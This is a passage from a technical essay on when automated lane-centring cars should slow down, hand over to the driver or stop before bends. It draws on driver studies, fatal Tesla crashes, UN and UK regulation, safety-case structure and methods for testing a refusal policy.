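Under the threshold rule, this predictor is worth using even though nearly all of its refusals are needless. When the car refuses, the chance that it would have failed is 95 in 2,093, or 4.5%, which is above the 2% threshold. Without the predictor, 100 failures at 50 units each cause 5,000 units of harm. With it, five failures and 2,093 handovers cause about 2,340 units, less than half as much.

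It will look much worse to the driver, because on a road with two bends per kilometre, like the CV-50, the car would hand over needlessly about every 25 km and for good reason only about every 530 km. Reducing false refusals from 2% to 0.1% would make about half of all refusals necessary. That target is demanding, but it would be easier to reach if the car slowed down for bends where speed is the only problem and handed over only for the rest.

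The proportion of refusals that are wrong also depends on the road. In one direction on the CV-50, the BMW could not take four of the 11 curves at the speed limit. A predictor with the same error rates would be wrong in fewer than 4% of its refusals there. An average false-refusal rate across all roads is therefore a poor guide to how a particular driver will see the system. Someone who drives mainly on gentle roads may learn to dismiss the refusals, even if someone who commutes on a winding road comes to trust them.

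### Ignored warnings and unused systems

The calculation above assumes that drivers respond. Someone who has taken over twenty times and found nothing wrong has a good reason not to hurry the next time. If drivers ignored half of the 95 requests that mattered, and the car then carried on into the bend, the total harm would rise to about 4,700 units and nearly all of the benefit would disappear. A car that slows down while it waits is much less vulnerable to this, because an ignored request does not lead straight to a failure.

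Drivers can also switch the system off. The best evidence on where they do so comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Its paper *Use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation on horizontal curves* (Hu, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) analysed driving on US interstates and other freeways in two Land Rover Evoques and two Volvo S90s. All four cars had adaptive cruise control, and the Volvos also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centring. Collision Repair Magazine reports that the study covered 39 drivers over four weeks.

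In the study, after allowing for traffic, the likelihood of using Pilot Assist was 74.6% lower on the sharpest curves, with a radius below about 700 m, than on straight roads and very gentle curves. These curves were not sharp by rural-road standards. At 70 mph, a 700 m curve requires only about 1.4 m/s² of lateral acceleration.

Much of this decline must have a cause other than drivers giving up on lane centring that fails in bends. The likelihood of using cruise control alone, which does not steer, fell by almost as much, 66.3% in the Volvos and 71.6% in the Land Rovers. Drivers may prefer to choose their own speed in a curve, and touching the brake switches cruise control off. The researchers also could not tell whether a driver had switched a system off or it had deactivated by itself, according to Collision Repair Magazine. The study found that these systems are often inactive in curves,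 but it cannot show that refusals put people off using them.

Disuse also carries a safety risk. Hu points out in the magazine that the crashes lane centring could help prevent are more likely on curves than on straight roads. A car that hands over before every curve loses that protection where it would help most, unless the driver steers better than the system would have.

Drivers may return to a system once it improves. IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* reports that drivers of the S90 used Pilot Assist for 11% of their freeway miles before a software update and 20% after it. Their use of cruise control alone fell from 11% to 8%, so some of the increase came from drivers who already used part of the system. Other things may also have changed between the two periods, but the increase is large enough to suggest that drivers noticed an improvement.

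Drivers would tolerate a loud alarm once a month but complain if it sounded at every other bend, so a manufacturer whose system often refuses has a commercial reason to make the warning unobtrusive. Camacho Torregrosa, Garcia and Llopis Castello note in *How to incorporate automated vehicles* that Level 2 systems often return control at a sharp curve or crest with little or no warning. They don't attribute this to drivers' complaints, and some systems may not detect the problem in time. But if complaints do lead to quieter warnings, false refusals make drivers more likely to miss the necessary ones.

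The effect on drivers' skill is less obvious. A system that drives all the easy stretches and hands back only the hard bends takes away ordinary practice, but each handover is practice at taking over. Yao tested 45 people in takeovers on three days and gave two-thirds of them training in between. Everyone's steering was steadier the second time, even without training, and had not noticeably worsened a week later. Those takeovers all had a visible cause, such as roadworks or a broken-down car. A driver who takes over and sees nothing wrong gets some steering practice but also learns that the request did not matter.

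### When a system rarely refuses

Keeping refusals rare, so that drivers don't start to ignore the system, may lead them to trust it too much. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, cite several studies in which drivers paid less attention and did more distracting things, such as texting, as they got used to Level 2 systems. They also cite surveys in which many people believed the technology could compensate for a distracted, drowsy or impaired driver.

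A crash in California may be an extreme case. Digital Trends reports that a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in October 2026 and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was on, and the driver has an obvious interest in blaming the car.

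The predictor in the base-rate example could encourage overtrust. It reduces failures in bends from about one every 500 km, which is often enough to keep most drivers wary, to about one every 10,000 km, which is rare enough that the driver may stop watching. Each remaining failure is then likely to do more harm. But the harm per failure would have to rise nearly 12-fold, from 50 units to about 580, before the policy became worse than having no predictor.

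A twelvefold increase is large but conceivable for silent failures, because one extra second of delay sharply raised the share of lane exits in Mole and colleagues' model. The strength of the policy therefore depends on how drivers behave after months without a failure, which is much harder to study than how they behave during an afternoon in a simulator.

Reducing overtrust is a poor reason to tolerate false refusals, because a needless handover on an easy bend interrupts the driver without helping them learn the system's limits. If the system refuses bends that look sharp, the driver can at least learn to expect those refusals.

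*Cooperative* lane centring, which stays on while the driver steers within the lane, may be a better way to keep drivers involved. Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 American owners of cars with Level 2 systems. Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative, while Tesla's and General Motors' switched lane centring off when the driver steered. The owners watched videos of driving situations and said what they would do. In every situation, those with cooperative systems were more likely to want to steer towards one side of the lane. They were also more likely to want their hands on the wheel when a large vehicle was in the next lane.

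These are stated intentions, and people who like to steer may choose different cars. Most owners in all four groups believed their system was cooperative, including those whose system wasn't. The survey excluded 1,491 people who could not find basic information in a picture of a dashboard, so confusion is probably more common among owners in general.

Even so, cooperative steering would make refusal less abrupt in a Level 2 car. A message about a sharp bend ahead could prompt the driver to start steering with the system while the road is still straight. As the bend tightened, the driver could add the force the system could not supply, while the system kept steering. With lane centring that switches off when the driver steers, the same input would leave the driver supplying all of the force.

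### Stopping as the last resort

A car almost never needs to stop because a bend is too sharp. At 30 km/h, the 250 m bend requires less than 0.3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, which even a weak steering system can supply. Stopping makes sense when slowing would not help and the driver does not respond, for example if the camera has lost the lane and the driver is asleep.

If the car has to stop, it should do so on the straight before the bend, where drivers behind can see it from farther away. With a hedge 5 m from the car's path on the inside of the 250 m bend, an approaching driver can see only about 100 m ahead. At 90 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 90 m to stop. On a wet road, where the driver might manage only 4 m/s², the distance is 116 m, and the driver would see a car stopped in the bend too late. To stop before the bend while braking at 1.5 m/s², the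 car must decide to stop at least 208 m before it.

A stationary car is a serious hazard on a motorway, even a straight one. Calinescu and colleagues note that the minimal risk manoeuvre of a Level 3 lane-keeping system involves stopping in a motorway lane, and argue that it should be a last resort. If the car had slowed down or asked the driver to take over earlier, it might have had better options.

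### Two Teslas stationary in live lanes

Stopping can be fatal. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in October 2025. In both cases, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 had stopped in a live lane of an American freeway and another vehicle hit it from behind.

The first crash happened at about 9.25 pm on 6 October, in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, an articulated lorry tried to avoid the Tesla, clipped it and overturned. The impact pushed the Tesla into the side of a second lorry, and the Tesla's 43-year-old driver died at the scene. Traffic in that lane travels at about 65 mph. A lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² after a reaction time of 1.5 s needs about 150 m to stop from that speed.

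The second happened just after 3 am on 31 October, on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A Ford F-350 pickup hit the whole width of the Tesla's rear, and the Tesla's driver died.

Electrek matched the Florida and Arizona crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA, using the place, month, time and model of car. Both reports list the driver-assistance system's status as "verified engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Tesla blacked out the description of each crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, calling them confidential business information. It is therefore unclear whether the drivers were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

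Nobody outside Tesla has established why the cars stopped. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know. Electrek suspects phantom braking but accepts that the driver may have had a medical emergency. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* raises the possibility that the drivers had fallen ill or asleep and that the system stopped the cars for that reason. In that case, the fallback would have worked as designed but still left each driver in the path of a lorry or a pickup.

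The federal rule requires a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 s before impact, so the "Verified engaged" entry does not by itself show what stopped the car or how long it had been stationary. Tesla holds data from both cars that could show this.

The lesson for designers depends on why the cars stopped. If they braked for something that wasn't there, the remedy is fewer false alarms. If they stopped because nobody responded, the remedy is to detect an unresponsive driver sooner and, where possible, to keep the car moving slowly to the hard shoulder. NHTSA's finding that unexpected braking posed little demonstrated hazard does not resolve this, because it concerned cars that slowed and let the vehicle behind get somewhat closer, whereas these two stopped completely.

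## The safety case for early handover

A manufacturer that builds a car to slow down, hand over or stop has to convince others that the car does so safely. Under the new UN rules for automated driving, an approval authority or, in some countries, a designated assessor reviews the manufacturer's safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

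For the car whose steering can supply 1.3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, the top claim might read:

*On the roads covered by its approval, this car causes less harm with the refusal policy than without it, and the harm that remains is acceptable.*

Both parts of the claim are necessary, because a policy could halve the harm done by a very poor system and still leave it too dangerous to sell. Harm must also include crashes that happen after the driver has taken over. Otherwise the manufacturer could satisfy the claim by handing over just before every difficulty.

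Six sub-claims support the top claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Main weakness today |
|---|---|---|
| The system identifies the failures that can be foreseen | Forecasts compared with outcomes, including missed refusals | Published predictors rarely give a rate of missed refusals |
| The forecast comes early enough | The distance from the bend at which the system decides, on real roads | A camera often sees too little of the road ahead |
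| The driver is able and ready | Ordinary drivers taking over and then steering the bend | Most experiments used simulators, and few included bends |
| The fallback works when the driver does not respond | Tests of slowing and stopping, including with poor visibility | A car that stops in a live lane may be hit |
| Needless refusals add less risk than the policy removes | False refusals, and crashes after handover | Little is known about drivers' responses after months of use |
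| Other measures keep unforeseeable failures acceptably rare | Fault analysis and records from cars in service | Silent failures are easy to miss in the records |

Small weaknesses in the first three sub-claims add up. Suppose the car meets 1,000 bends that it cannot complete. The system forecasts failure in 95% of them, 95% of those forecasts come early enough, and 95% of the drivers who get an early request take the bend well. Only about 857 bends then end well. The system misses 50 and warns too late in about 48, and in the other 45 the driver copes badly or does not respond. The fallback can help with some of the late warnings and unresponsive drivers, but not with the 50 bends where the system did not forecast failure.

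### Faults and limits

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic safety, covers hazards caused by system malfunctions. Because a torque cap is not a malfunction, a manufacturer could follow the standard fully and still sell a car that runs wide in the 250 m bend.

ISO 21448 covers the limits of a system that is working as designed, as well as reasonably foreseeable misuse. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones. Most of the case for early handover belongs under this standard, since a bend that needs more torque than the cap allows is a known hazard, and declining to take it is one way to reduce the risk. A crash in the forecasting software itself is a fault, which ISO 26262 covers.

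Unlike the previous two standards, the American standard UL 4600 is mainly about how to set out a whole safety case. It requires the developer to address a long list of topics, obtain an independent assessment and keep checking the claims after the vehicle is on sale, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. It covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it is of limited help in supporting the claim that a driver will be ready. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, fits better because it covers the design and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. A Level 2 manufacturer can use the methods in either document, although neither was meant for driver assistance.

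### Safety goals for lane centring

Becker and colleagues show how the ISO 26262 part of such a case begins. They applied the standard's concept phase, which precedes detailed design, to a generic lane-centring system. They identified five hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, graded each one, turned the hazards into five safety goals and derived 47 functional safety requirements from the goals. The analysis also produced 26 additional requirements.

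One hazard is that the system steers too little while engaged and the car leaves its lane or the road, as happens in the 250 m bend. The corresponding safety goal is to prevent the car from leaving its lane because of insufficient steering. Becker and colleagues looked for causes among electrical and electronic failures, but a manufacturer could keep the goal and add the torque cap, worn markings and low sun as causes.

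They also used systems-theoretic process analysis, in which the analyst considers how each control action could lead to harm. The actions they examined included disengaging lane centring and the driver resuming steering, so they treated handover as a possible source of danger as well as a remedy.

The same method applies to a takeover request. The request may never come, or it may come when the car could have finished the bend. It may come too late, or so early that the driver sees nothing wrong and gives control back. The system may also stop steering before the driver has started. To prevent this, the system should keep steering until it detects the driver's effort at the wheel, a requirement that a designer could easily forget.

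Becker and colleagues give all five hazards the strictest grade, D, wherever the driver may be disengaged, which limits how much credit a manufacturer can claim for early handover. Calling drivers early may ensure that they are engaged before a mapped bend, but an electronic fault can occur without being forecast, so the hardware still has to meet grade D.

### Failures the system can foresee

A manufacturer can make its forecasts look better by choosing what counts as foreseeable, and the wording of Regulation No 171 leaves some room for this. UNECE uses "shall" for what a system must always do and "shall aim to" for what it should generally do but may not always manage. A Level 2 system "shall aim to" detect its boundaries, but it "shall" inform the driver once it identifies that it is approaching one. A system that detects fewer boundaries is therefore required to give fewer warnings.

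Counting every failure, including those nobody has explained, avoids this problem. Suppose a manufacturer's records contain 200 cases of cars running wide in bends. In 125 of them the car had reached a declared boundary, and the system had forecast 120 of those. The manufacturer could report a success rate of 96%, but the system forecast only 60% of all the failures. An approval authority most needs to examine the 75 cases in which the car had not reached a declared boundary.

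Regulation No 171 gives the authority some leverage here, because the manufacturer has to justify any boundary that the system cannot detect. It also has to describe what the car does, and how it remains safe, if the system stays active beyond a boundary.

### Enough warning

A critic can fairly object that early forecasts will often be wrong and that accurate ones will come too late. At 90 km/h, a camera with an 80 m view allows only 3.2 s, and better software cannot extend that to 10 s.

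The objection is strong against a policy that relies only on handover, but much weaker if the car can also slow down. The manufacturer can also limit the car's speed to suit what it can see. On an unmapped road, a car travelling at 80 km/h could brake at 1.5 m/s² to 58 km/h within the 80 m that its camera covers, ignoring the time it needs to recognise the bend. It could then take the 250 m bend by itself. Journeys would be slower on roads without a good map.

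A safety case should therefore state a distance as well as a time. The claim "in 99% of refused bends, the request comes at least 300 m before the bend" is worth making because testing could show it to be false, whereas "the driver receives adequate warning" cannot be tested.

### A driver who is ready

Average takeover times show little about whether a particular driver is ready at a given moment. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, note that giving a driver enough time to react does not guarantee a safe takeover. They report that earlier attempts to predict how quickly or how well a driver would take over were 61% to 79% accurate, which they consider insufficient for real vehicles.

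Their own system, DeepTake, uses the driver's physiological signals and current activity, vehicle data and a pre-drive survey to predict whether the driver will respond, how long that will take and how well the driver will then steer. In their experiment, the takeover time ended when the participant pressed two buttons on the steering wheel to claim control, which a person can do before understanding the road. They also measured takeover quality as participants swerved around an obstacle, which is a different task from following a bend.

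A manufacturer has to show that the car usually recognises when a driver isn't ready and then slows down instead of handing over, but not that every driver is always ready. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the cybersecurity company AUTOCRYPT, the new UN rules for automated driving similarly require a system that relies on a person as its fallback to check that person's readiness before transferring control.

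The definition of readiness is still under discussion. An April 2026 proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), lists the zones where the user might need to have looked, including the windscreen, the mirrors and the instrument display. In some situations, a look at one zone could be enough. If that zone were the instrument display, the check would not show whether the driver had seen the bend. UNECE's Level 2 rule is stricter on this point because it excludes the dashboard and instrument panel when a system assesses whether the driver is looking where they should.

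### When nobody responds

The fallback may depend on the same camera and steering motor that could not handle the bend, in which case it may well fail too.

Whether the doubt is justified depends on what has failed. A motor that is too weak for the bend at 90 km/h is strong enough at 58 km/h, but slowing down does not help a camera that can no longer detect the lane. The car then needs another way to stay on the road while it stops, such as a map with accurate positioning or a second kind of sensor, and the safety case has to show that glare or dust will not disable both the camera and its backup at once.

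The guidance on the new rules is also unfinished on this point. In April 2026, SAE proposed that systems with and without a human fallback should both aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Four days later, the European Commission proposed an explanation of how much testing of the fallback response is enough. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the proposed text encourages manufacturers to justify the number and choice of their scenarios, but removes references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

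If 30 people take part in a test and all respond safely, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. A manufacturer could therefore explain its choice of scenarios very well and still have tested too few people to support its safety claim.

For Level 2 cars, the existing text of Regulation No 171 requires a system to go into stand-by when it exceeds a boundary. Taken literally, this could stop the car from helping a sleeping driver just when the road becomes too difficult. A proposed amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would exempt the function that responds to an unavailable driver. UNECE's working party adopted the amendment in May 2026 and sent it on for a vote in November.

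### Needless refusals

The harm from needless refusals is hard to find in crash records. If a driver frustrated by them switches lane centring off and later drifts off the road, the crash will appear as ordinary driver error. Pakdamanian and colleagues add that frequent alarms can startle drivers and increase their stress. A manufacturer that counted only crashes during or just after a refusal would miss most of this harm.

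The car can log how quickly drivers answer each request, so the manufacturer can check whether they respond more slowly to the twentieth than to the first. It can also record whether drivers still use lane centring on winding roads after three months. Neither figure measures harm directly, but if both get worse, they cast doubt on the sub-claim well before crash statistics do. The manufacturer should state in advance how much deterioration would lead it to change the policy.

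Regulation No 171 addresses a related nuisance by requiring manufacturers to prevent rapid switching between stand-by and active modes. On a road like the CV-50, a system that reactivated after every bend it declined could pass the steering back and forth between itself and the driver several times a minute.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

A critic could argue that declining manoeuvres prevents the manageable failures but leaves the worst ones, which drivers then face after growing used to a system that rarely fails.

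This is right about the failures that remain, but it does not follow that their number or severity must rise. A manufacturer can reduce their effects without predicting them. UNECE defines *controllability* as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition occurs, and requires a Level 2 system to remain controllable when it fails or reaches a boundary. Permitted strategies include limiting steering output, monitoring the driver and adjusting the car's position in the lane.

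Lane position is easy to change, but changing it adds little time. In the 250 m bend at 90 km/h, a car with 0.9 m of room on the outside and a shortfall of 1.2 m/s² reaches the line in 1.22 s. If it takes the bend 0.2 m closer to the inside, it has 1.1 m of room and reaches the line in 1.35 s. The extra 0.13 s will give some slow responders enough time to act, but the driver still needs to be watching.

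At Level 3, the driver's ability to control the car after a fault is a poor defence, because the driver may be reading. The system needs enough backup hardware to keep steering after a fault, at least until the car has slowed down or the driver has taken over. The manufacturer then has to show, using records from cars in service, that undetected failures are as rare as it assumed.

### Moving the blame

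The most serious objection to early handover is that it may move crashes from the system's record to the driver's without preventing them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the driver's position. The human in an automated system may protect the technology and its maker by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the impact.

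The 100,000 bends from the base-rate example show how this could happen. The system cannot finish 100 of them. With the predictor, it attempts only five of those 100 and hands over in 2,093 bends in total. Suppose one mid-bend failure in 20 ends in a crash. The total number of crashes then depends on how often drivers crash after taking over.

| | No refusals | Refusals, 1 crash per 1,000 handovers | Refusals, 3 crashes per 1,000 handovers |
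|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with the system steering | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Crashes after handover | 0 | 2.09 | 6.28 |
| All crashes | 5 | 2.34 | 6.53 |

Crashes with the system steering fall by 95% in both columns with refusals, but total crashes fall by about half in one and rise by nearly a third in the other. A manufacturer that published only the top row could report the same success in either case. The break-even point is about 2.3 crashes per 1,000 handovers. These rates are invented, and establishing the real ones would require following each handover to the end of the bend.

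Reporting rules do not always cover crashes that follow an early handover. Under Regulation No 171, a manufacturer must notify the authority of a serious collision if the system was on at the time or within the previous 5 s. Stand-by counts as on, so a car that hands over and waits in stand-by is covered. But if the system requests a handover 10 s before a bend and the driver switches it off at once, a crash in the bend falls outside the window. The American rule, with its 30 s window, would include it.

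UNECE also requires a report at least once a year that includes the number of times systems switched themselves off because they had exceeded a boundary. The minimum reporting requirements do not cover advance warnings or what happened after drivers acted on them. If early handover replaced mid-bend deactivations, the reported number would fall even if drivers were crashing more often. Manufacturers and authorities can agree to report additional information, and the number of crashes within 30 s of a handover would be a sensible addition.

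### Level 2: the driver was responsible all along

At Level 2, the driver remains legally responsible after an early handover, but the warning gives them a fairer chance of meeting that responsibility. If the system runs out of torque halfway round the 250 m bend, the driver has about a second to prevent a lane departure and is likely to be blamed if the car leaves its lane. A driver who gets 10 s of warning on a straight road can reasonably be expected to do better.

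This answer works only if the warning is useful. A log entry that reads "driver warned" looks much the same whether the warning came 10 s or 1 s before the crash, and it may make the driver seem careless in either case. Investigators should compare the time the driver had with the time ordinary drivers need to take over.

UNECE places several duties on the manufacturer that support this comparison. The system's messages must be timely and unambiguous. The manufacturer must provide free information, in plain, non-technical language, about the system's limits and what the car does when it reaches them, and must not describe the system misleadingly. UNECE concedes that neither the regulation nor the authority can guarantee that drivers will read or understand this material, so a manual is weak evidence that a driver knew about a particular bend.

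Giving the driver advance information can even allow the system to steer harder. Cars and vans may exceed the usual lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s² if the system gives the driver visual information about the situation, is not issuing a disengagement warning and remains controllable, and the vehicle is within the speed limit. But if the steering cut out at 3.5 m/s², a car with 0.9 m of room would reach the line in about 0.7 s, so an image on the dashboard would do little for a driver who was not already prepared to steer.

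The original text of the rules came into force in September 2024, and a first series of amendments has been binding since 26 September 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a second series. Countries normally have six months to object, so the second series is unlikely to take effect before the very end of 2026.

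The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, opposes the second series. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it calls the resulting technology "Level 2++" and warns that cars will be able to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on every type of road.

The blame objection is stronger for overtaking than for a bend, because the driver chose the road with the bend in it but may not have wanted to overtake. The 2024 text provides for at least 3 s of notice before a system-initiated manoeuvre, but only "where possible". If there is any real doubt that the system can finish the manoeuvre, it should stay in its lane.

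### Level 3: responsibility changes hands

A Level 3 system is responsible for the driving until the driver takes over, so a handover transfers both the task and the responsibility to the driver. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to design systems that hand over too readily, and the law has to prevent them from using handovers to avoid responsibility.

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected.

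The United States belongs to a separate agreement, under which the forum adopted a parallel set of rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process for adopting some or all of them, and can decline them if it gives written reasons. As of late 2026, Regulation No 157 therefore remains the main UN rule for a Level 3 car that keeps its lane.

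The new rules may leave unclear whether an automated driving system (ADS) is responsible for a collision seconds after it hands over control. Sidley quotes a requirement in the draft global text that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If the ADS hands over 2 s before a bend and the driver runs wide and crashes, the ADS was not driving when the collision happened. Inside Global Tech notes that the ADS must also manage transitions between automated and manual control. A safety case should treat a handover that comes too late for the driver to respond safely as a failure of that duty, even if the driver was in control at the time of the collision.

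The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more explicit about who is responsible and when. It calls the person in the driving seat of a car like this the *user-in-charge*. While an authorised system is driving, that person is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. If the car needs the person to drive, it issues a transition demand with a fixed period for taking control. The period must be long enough for the person to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely and legally throughout. The car must also respond safely if the person does not take control.

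The immunity ends when the user-in-charge takes control or when the period runs out, even if they have done nothing. The Act does not give this protection to Level 2 drivers. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 the Act does not yet govern ordinary handovers.

Suppose a car under this scheme issues a transition demand 250 m before the bend, giving the user-in-charge 10 s to take over. If the car runs off the road after 6 s while they are still reading, they are not to blame for the driving. If they take the wheel after 3 s and run wide in the bend, they are immediately responsible as the driver, even though the simulator drivers studied by Merat and colleagues needed 35 to 40 s to steer steadily again.

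The scheme also gives a cautious user a reason to wait, because responding at once ends the immunity after 3 s instead of the full 10 s. A user who waits the full 10 s takes over at the entrance to the bend, the worst place to do so. The manufacturer can avoid this by issuing the demand early enough for the 10 s to end on the straight, at least 5 s before the bend.

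## Testing a refusal policy

A manufacturer that claims its car refuses the right bends in good time has to measure how often the car starts a bend it cannot finish, how often it declines one it could have finished, how much warning the driver actually gets, and what happens after the driver takes over. A good result on one of these measures can hide a bad result on another. For example, a car that refused every bend would never start one it could not finish, but it would also decline all the bends it could have finished.

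### The four measures

A bend is unfinishable if the car cannot complete it at the speed the system planned to drive. The *missed-refusal rate* is the share of unfinishable bends that the car starts, and the *false-refusal rate* is the share of finishable bends that it declines. In the earlier example of 100,000 bends, the car started 5 of the 100 it could not finish, a missed-refusal rate of 5%, and declined 1,998 of the 99,900 it could finish, a false-refusal rate of 2%.

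The miss rate depends on which bends a manufacturer counts. The system misses one in twenty of the bends it should decline, but dividing the same five misses by all 100,000 bends gives a rate of 1 in 20,000, which makes the system look far more reliable.

Warning time is the time between the takeover request and the car reaching the bend at its actual speed. An average can mislead here too, because a car that gives 12 s before most bends and 2 s before one in fifty still averages 11.8 s. Testers also need to set a minimum warning time in advance and count any request that gives less as a missed refusal, because otherwise a request made half a second before the bend would count as a success.

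To measure the outcome, testers have to track the car to the end of the bend and record its greatest drift, any lane crossing and any crash, whether the driver or the system was steering. If the car slowed down instead of handing over, the same record shows whether it got round the bend, and rear sensors can show how close the vehicle behind came.

### Why a low disengagement count proves nothing

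It is much easier to count how often a system switches itself off, but a low count can be falsely reassuring because a system can lower it by refusing less. Without refusals, the car in the example would fail in 100 bends instead of 5. If it ran wide each time without switching off, its disengagement count would be zero. With refusals, it would fail a twentieth as often but have a count of at least 2,093 if it handed over at every refusal.

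A high disengagement count is equally hard to interpret, because the disengagements may be calm handovers on the straight or steering that cuts out halfway round a bend. The count is informative only if testers also record where each disengagement happened and how often the car left its lane with the system still on.

### Replaying recorded drives

The cheapest way to test a refusal policy is to run the forecasting software on recordings of earlier journeys. The software receives the recorded images, speed and map position, and testers compare its forecasts with what the car went on to do. They can also compare two versions of the software on the same bends. Replay shows how far before each bend the software would have refused, which sets an upper limit on the warning time.

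However, replay cannot show what the software's braking would have achieved, because the recorded car does not respond to it. If the software would have started braking 122 m before the bend, the car in the recording still carries on at 90 km/h. The labels may also be unsuitable, as in the OpenLKA recordings, where a disengagement counts as a failure wherever it happens. Wang and colleagues also encouraged drivers in the Florida part of that collection to use lane keeping as much as they safely could, which is a good way to collect failures but makes the recordings unlike ordinary use.

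Testers can also use recordings of people driving by hand. From the car's speed and rate of rotation, they can calculate the lateral acceleration each bend required and work out whether a steering motor with a known torque cap could have produced it. The recordings don't show the errors that build up when the system is steering, because a human kept the car in its lane.

### Simulation

In a simulator, testers can vary the radius, speed, grip and condition of the lane markings independently. Seventeen radii, seventeen speeds, four levels of grip and five of marking quality make 5,780 combinations. Repeating each one 100 times with different random sensor errors takes 578,000 runs, which a computer can manage easily. Most of the runs should be close to the system's limit, where the forecast is hardest to get right.

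The great advantage of simulation is that testers can run the same bend twice, with and without the refusal, to learn whether the refusal was necessary. But the result holds only for the simulated car. If the simulator left out the steering motor's limits, as the Zhejiang predictor did, the simulated car would get round a bend where a real motor would hit its torque cap, and testers would record no missed refusal.

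### Raising the speed until the system gives up

Testers can find the system's real limit on a track or road. With refusals switched off, they can raise the speed through a bend in small steps until the system fails, as García and colleagues did near Valencia. They can then switch refusals on and find the speed at which the car begins to decline the same bend.

The car that can supply 1.3 m/s² can take the 250 m bend at up to 65 km/h. A policy of refusing from 60 km/h would produce false refusals between 60 and 65 km/h, while a policy of refusing from 70 km/h would miss refusals between 65 and 70 km/h.

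Close to the limit, the car may make the turn on one pass and run wide on the next, so a few passes prove little. Even if it succeeds in ten out of ten attempts, its failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

Systems can also perform better on a test track than on public roads. In trials by IIHS (2018), all five cars avoided a stationary target on the track with adaptive cruise control on. On public roads, however, the engineers noted cases in which every model except the Tesla Model 3 failed to respond to stopped vehicles. Fresh lane markings on a track may also be easier for a camera to detect than those on public roads.

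### Tests with drivers

None of these methods shows what a driver does after a handover. Simulators let people fail safely, while closed roads let them feel the car's movement and the weight of the steering. A useful experiment would put the same drivers through the same bend under three conditions, in random order: with a handover on the straight, with a steering failure halfway round, and with no automation, the comparison that the Iowa study lacked.

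Such experiments are too small to measure crash rates. To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 2.3 per 1,000 handovers, the break-even point in the safety-case example, researchers would need about 1,300 handovers without a crash. An experiment in which 60 drivers each take over four times provides only 240. Researchers therefore have to use drift or lane crossings as a substitute.

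Researchers could study handovers in real traffic with a setup like the one in the BMW test car in Phoenix. Witt and colleagues gave its safety driver buttons to withdraw the hands-free function and issue warnings. The same buttons could trigger a handover at a set distance before a bend.

They also interviewed 18 participants afterwards. Eight thought the system was responsible for the driving, and four thought it would always warn them early if they had to intervene. Everyone had nevertheless reacted quickly to the drifts. A refusal policy might well make the belief in early warnings more common, because a driver who has had ten good warnings has some reason to expect another. An experiment that lasts an afternoon is unlikely to detect this.

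### What a refusal hides

When a car refuses a bend, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. This *counterfactual problem* affects every record of a car that acts on its own forecasts.

In the 100,000 bends, the manufacturer would see 2,093 refusals and 5 failures, but not that 95 of the refusals were necessary. The record would look the same if only 5 had been necessary, even though the system would then have missed half of the bends it could not complete instead of 5%.

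Testers can recover some of the missing information. Steering torque in a bend grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car that slows to 58 km/h and uses 45% of its available torque would have needed about 108% at 90 km/h. The refusal was therefore probably necessary. This calculation works for the steering motor, but it can't show whether a camera would have lost the lane.

After refusing a lane change, the car can keep monitoring the gap. If another vehicle fills it within four seconds, the refusal looks sensible. This evidence is imperfect because the other driver might have held back if the car had signalled.

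### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, the forecasting software runs in customers' cars and logs each refusal it would have made, but the cars attempt the bends as before. The manufacturer can then compare forecasts with outcomes on ordinary roads, including at bends the software would have refused.

Driver intervention complicates the comparison. An attentive driver may brake or steer before a bend that looks too tight, and testers then cannot know whether the vehicle would have completed it unaided. If they discard those bends, the remaining bends will tend to be easier than average.

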